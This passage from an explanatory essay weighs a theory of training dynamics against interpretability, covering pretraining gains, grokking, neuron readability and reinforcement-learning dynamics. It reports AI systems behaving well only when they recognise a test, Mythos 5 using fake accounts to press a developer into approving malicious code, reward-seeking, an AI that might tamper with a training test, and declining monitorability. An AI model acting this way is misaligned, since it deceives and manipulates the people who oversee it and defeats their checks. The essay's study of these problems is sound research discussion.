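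The earlier figures are consistent with that account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining had hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the factor of seven is partly a comparison with an unusually slow period. The post also mentions two possible problems with the measurements: OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and it had little test data.

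Pretraining loss also doesn't measure much of what happened in those three years. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Some of the gains from methods may have come from what Raschka calls "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. OpenAI measures loss on code, so changing that amount could improve the curve quite directly.

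Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate these sources of progress. They trained small models with different combinations of the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models, including better optimisers and architectures, by a factor of 3.7.

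The result seems to weaken the case for theory, because people can improve data by trial and error, for example by filtering it in several ways and keeping the version that trains the best model. But Patel and Han think changes to the models mattered mainly because they made more computing power usable. As networks grow, their gradients can explode or vanish, and researchers had to find designs that prevented this. These are problems of training dynamics, so theory could have helped, although the experiment doesn't show whether researchers derived their solutions or stumbled on them.

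Patel and Han's results also bear on Tian's prediction about scarce data. If data have driven most of the progress, and developers can filter a fixed supply only so far, progress could stall unless AI-generated data make up the shortfall. Tian expects understanding training dynamics to be useful in those conditions. Patel and Han have no particular reason to think that progress will stall, and OpenAI's 2026 figures show no sign that a stall has begun.

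Automation may also make trial and error much easier. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many improvements in data by running experiments. 虎嗅网 reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has already contributed to insights about pretraining. Tian's company plans to automate the tedious and repetitive parts of research first. If it succeeds, it may increase how much trial and error can achieve, although Tian considers that approach more limited.

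### How far theory could reach

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, an April 2026 paper, takes the optimistic position and drew criticism on LessWrong. Whether its title proves right will depend a good deal on what people expect such a theory to predict.

Developers can already predict the loss quite well by fitting formulas to smaller runs. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a public test in which the Marin team published a forecast loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion weights. The finished model did at least slightly better. Such a forecast gives developers some idea of how good a model will be before training starts, even if they know nothing about its features. That weakens Tian's point that people who don't understand a model must often wait until the end to judge it.

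Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But particular abilities are harder to forecast than general strength. When OpenAI published its record, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

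A first-principles theory of features might fill that gap, but it would be very hard to build. Tian could identify every peak of the energy function for modular addition because arithmetic has an exact and simple structure. Human writing can't be described so briefly, so even a correct equation for how a language model trains might not yield a list of features that anyone could write down.

A less ambitious theory could still be useful. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and a theory of training might likewise predict overall quantities without identifying individual features. GaLore describes the structure of gradients, and *The Path Not Taken* describes where the weights change. Neither depends on knowing what the model has learned.

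## Interpretability and trust in trained models

In the June 2026 interview on 虎嗅网, Chen Qian summarised Tian's argument that people must solve interpretability whether scaling succeeds or fails. If scaling succeeds, people must make sure that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, does no harm. If it fails, they must learn why the models break down where they do. Tian did not dispute this summary.

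The argument shows that interpretability would be useful whether or not scaling succeeds, which makes it attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on the future of scaling. It does not show that interpretability is necessary. If scaling succeeds, the finished model is what has to be safe. Developers could test its behaviour, restrict what it can access or look inside it, all without knowing how its weights got their values. They need a theory of training only if those checks miss too much, or if they want to predict which kinds of training would produce a harmful model.

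The case for a theory of training dynamics is stronger if scaling fails, because the cause may lie in the training. For example, a model with the reversal curse learns that A is B but fails to infer that B is A. Researchers inspecting the finished model might find that it has no link from B back to A, but they would not know whether more training of the same kind would create one. The gradient analysis that Tian co-authored answers that question for simplified models. However, engineers can often find the cause of such a failure by changing one thing and training again.

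### What tests of behaviour can miss

The simplest way to decide whether to trust a model is to watch what it does, but this works less well if the model can recognise a test. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body that tests new models before release, reports in the post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people catch misbehaviour are weakening. In the research behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say some are weakening faster than they expected. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned 'mental arithmetic' and can dodge monitoring too?").

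When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour may be a response to the test or may be how it would behave anywhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over this. During an AISI evaluation, the earlier model Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible. More tests of the same sort won't settle this, since the models would behave well in tests under either explanation.

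*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which an investigator uses interpretability tools to read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the readouts connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers could find out by suppressing the internal signal of awareness and repeating the test, but they first need a reliable way to locate that signal.

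### Two routes to the same waves

Modular addition is a good task for comparing inspection of a trained network with a theory of its training, because researchers have applied both to it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed the computations of a small Transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 at 113. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that reverse-engineers a network's computations, usually after training.

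They found that the network turned each number into waves at five main frequencies, out of 56 possible ones, and combined them into waves that depended on the sum a + b. Leaving out the strength of each wave, its score for a candidate answer c was roughly

Σ cos θₖ(a + b − c), with θₖ = 2πk/113 and k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

At the correct answer every cosine is 1, so the total is 5. If c is one too high, the cosines partly cancel and the total is about −2. A single wave with k = 1 would give 1 for the correct answer and 0.998 for its neighbour, so having several frequencies helps to separate them. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing frequencies from the network's activity. The network could no longer add when they removed the five frequencies, but removing the others did little harm.

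Tian starts from the gradient of a simpler network without attention, rather than from a finished network. His results on features and data therefore cover clocks that nobody has trained a network on yet, and one could not derive these results by examining a single finished network.

However, Tian's theory does not identify the five frequencies that Nanda's network learned, because it makes all the peaks equally high. It also describes a gradient that keeps pushing units towards frequencies they have not yet learned, whereas Nanda's network used only five. The network Tian analyses has a different design and loss, so these differences do not contradict his theory, but someone relying on the theory alone would have described Nanda's network wrongly.

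Nanda and colleagues also came close to what Tian wants for judging a half-trained model. They tracked the waves during training and saw them form between about epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400, while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. Accuracy rose sharply only afterwards, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. They tracked the waves without deriving anything from the gradient, but their main measures relied on the five frequencies, which they had found by examining the finished network, so nobody would have known what to measure on a first run. A theory that identified the features in advance would solve this, and Tian's theory does so for modular addition, except for the choice of frequencies.

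### How readable language models are

No theory lists a language model's features, so researchers have to discover them by inspecting the model. For years most thought it was hopeless to look in the most obvious place, the individual neurons of the feed-forward layers, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the network's activity into cleaner features.

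In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, the Goodfire team treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. They estimated that roughly 90% of these sides had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. They did not yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

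Part of the argument draws on Cammarata's observation of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the finished model these functions look unrelated, but they make sense to anyone who saw how the neuron developed. This is evidence that training dynamics matter to interpretability, though Cammarata did not derive the pattern from theory.

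Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of an Anthropic fellowship. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it added the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

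These findings make inspection look considerably more promising, but being able to read a neuron is still far from understanding the whole model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and Chris Potts of Stanford thinks Cammarata's post is little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a report on the site Newsroom America.

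A further difficulty is that people have more neurons to read as models grow, even if every neuron is readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, argues that neurons are sparse, meaning only a small share matters for any one token. inneratom-ai (2026) checked this on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by counting how many neurons each had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

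Partial readings can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and someone who only asked the models questions could easily have concluded that it was gone. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

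Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks and now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, roughly whether it will act as its developers intend. Inspection alone isn't enough for this, because the prediction has to be made before the model exists.

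### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

A model can do well in training for the wrong reasons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A language model might similarly learn to please whatever grades its answers instead of doing the task its users want. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

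Højmark and colleagues tested for reward seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. A good theory of training would have let us predict the effect in one model and not in the other.

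Several researchers are now trying to build such theories. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduced a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They want measurements that can test the mostly qualitative arguments people now make about these pressures.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same problem with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution:

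Change in average trait = Cov(w, s)/w̄ + E(w Δs)/w̄

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the weight training gives that answer, and w̄ is the average weight. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait get more weight, and E is an average over answers. The first term describes selection. The second, called transmission, covers Δs, the change in a given answer's trait score.

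Suppose half of a model's answers have a cheerful tone. Cheerful answers are correct 60% of the time and the others 40%, and training weights each answer by its chance of being correct. The covariance between cheerful tone and weight is 0.05 and the average weight is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives an increase of 0.1, so the share of cheerful answers rises from 50% to 60%. The cheerful tone spreads because it happened to occur more often with correct answers, even though tone was not graded.

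In one experiment, the traits were features that a sparse autoencoder had found inside a language model. The researchers froze enough of the model to make the Price equation's transmission term zero, then trained it on school maths problems for 20 steps. The equation accurately accounted for how the features changed, but this is unsurprising because it is true by definition when every term is measured exactly. A more informative result was that a feature's correlation with reward at the start was associated with the direction in which it later moved, though the size and course of the change varied from feature to feature. The experiment also combines the two routes, using interpretability to find the features and a theory of training to track them.

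*Physics of RL* suggests why reward-seeking in particular might spread. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every kind of task, while a habit that suits one kind is useless in most others, so more varied training should favour reward-seeking. In the post's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework leads to a similar prediction when the amount of computation is fixed.

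This work supports Tian's view that people need to study training as well as its results, but it gives less support to his method. The Price equation treats a trait as a unit that training favours or disfavours, and researchers can use it without solving for the weights. That makes it practical for language models, but the equation cannot explain how a new trait first appears.

### Interpretability at Recursive Superintelligence

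Tian's company, Recursive Superintelligence, intends to speed up the production of new models, which makes all of these problems more urgent. It announced itself in May 2026 with $650 million in funding, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It plans to use AI to improve AI, then use the improved system to do so again, a process called recursive self-improvement. Tian told readers of 虎嗅网 that the eventual goal is a system that takes in computing resources and produces new knowledge.

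Tian wants to use interpretability at the company for two purposes. One is safety, since people who understand a model's internal mechanisms can roughly judge what threats it may pose. The other is to judge a training run before it ends. This would be even more useful to the company than to most developers, because a self-improving system has to decide repeatedly which runs get more computation.

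The two purposes could conflict. If an automated system keeps whichever models score best on an internal measure, it will also tend to keep models with faults that the measure misses, which makes the measure a poorer guide to safety. The company could reduce this risk by reserving some measures for safety checks and never using them to choose between models.

Chen Qian asked Tian where the boundary lies between ideas that exceed human expectations and a loss of control. He answered that interpretability is again the key. If people know what a model has discovered while exploring, they can evaluate the discovery. If they can also examine its internal mechanisms, they can judge whether it has crossed that boundary or only found something new. For example, an AI that halves the time needed to train a model may have invented a better optimiser, or it may have tampered with the test that decides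 when training is finished. People could tell which by inspecting the AI, if they can understand what they see.

Tian thinks people can still act as judges because AI does not yet match their standards of evaluation. As AI improves, he expects evaluation to depend more on whether the final results are useful and satisfying. This would have the same weakness as behavioural tests, because a reward-seeking model may also produce satisfying results.

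A more basic objection is that automated research may change models faster than anyone can understand them. Chen Qian asked Tian whether interpretability would become harder once AI could modify its own code or weights and design its own experiments. Tian replied that interpretability matters more than it used to. That is a good reason to work on it, but it leaves open whether understanding can keep up.

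There is probably still some time. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and, though uncertain, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

Automation can also speed up work on safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

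But those agents worked by raising scores on safety benchmarks, which doesn't require knowing why a method works. Such progress could make models safer without helping people understand them better. The proofs in Li₂ are a more hopeful precedent, because Tian found them with the help of language models and they explain why something works.
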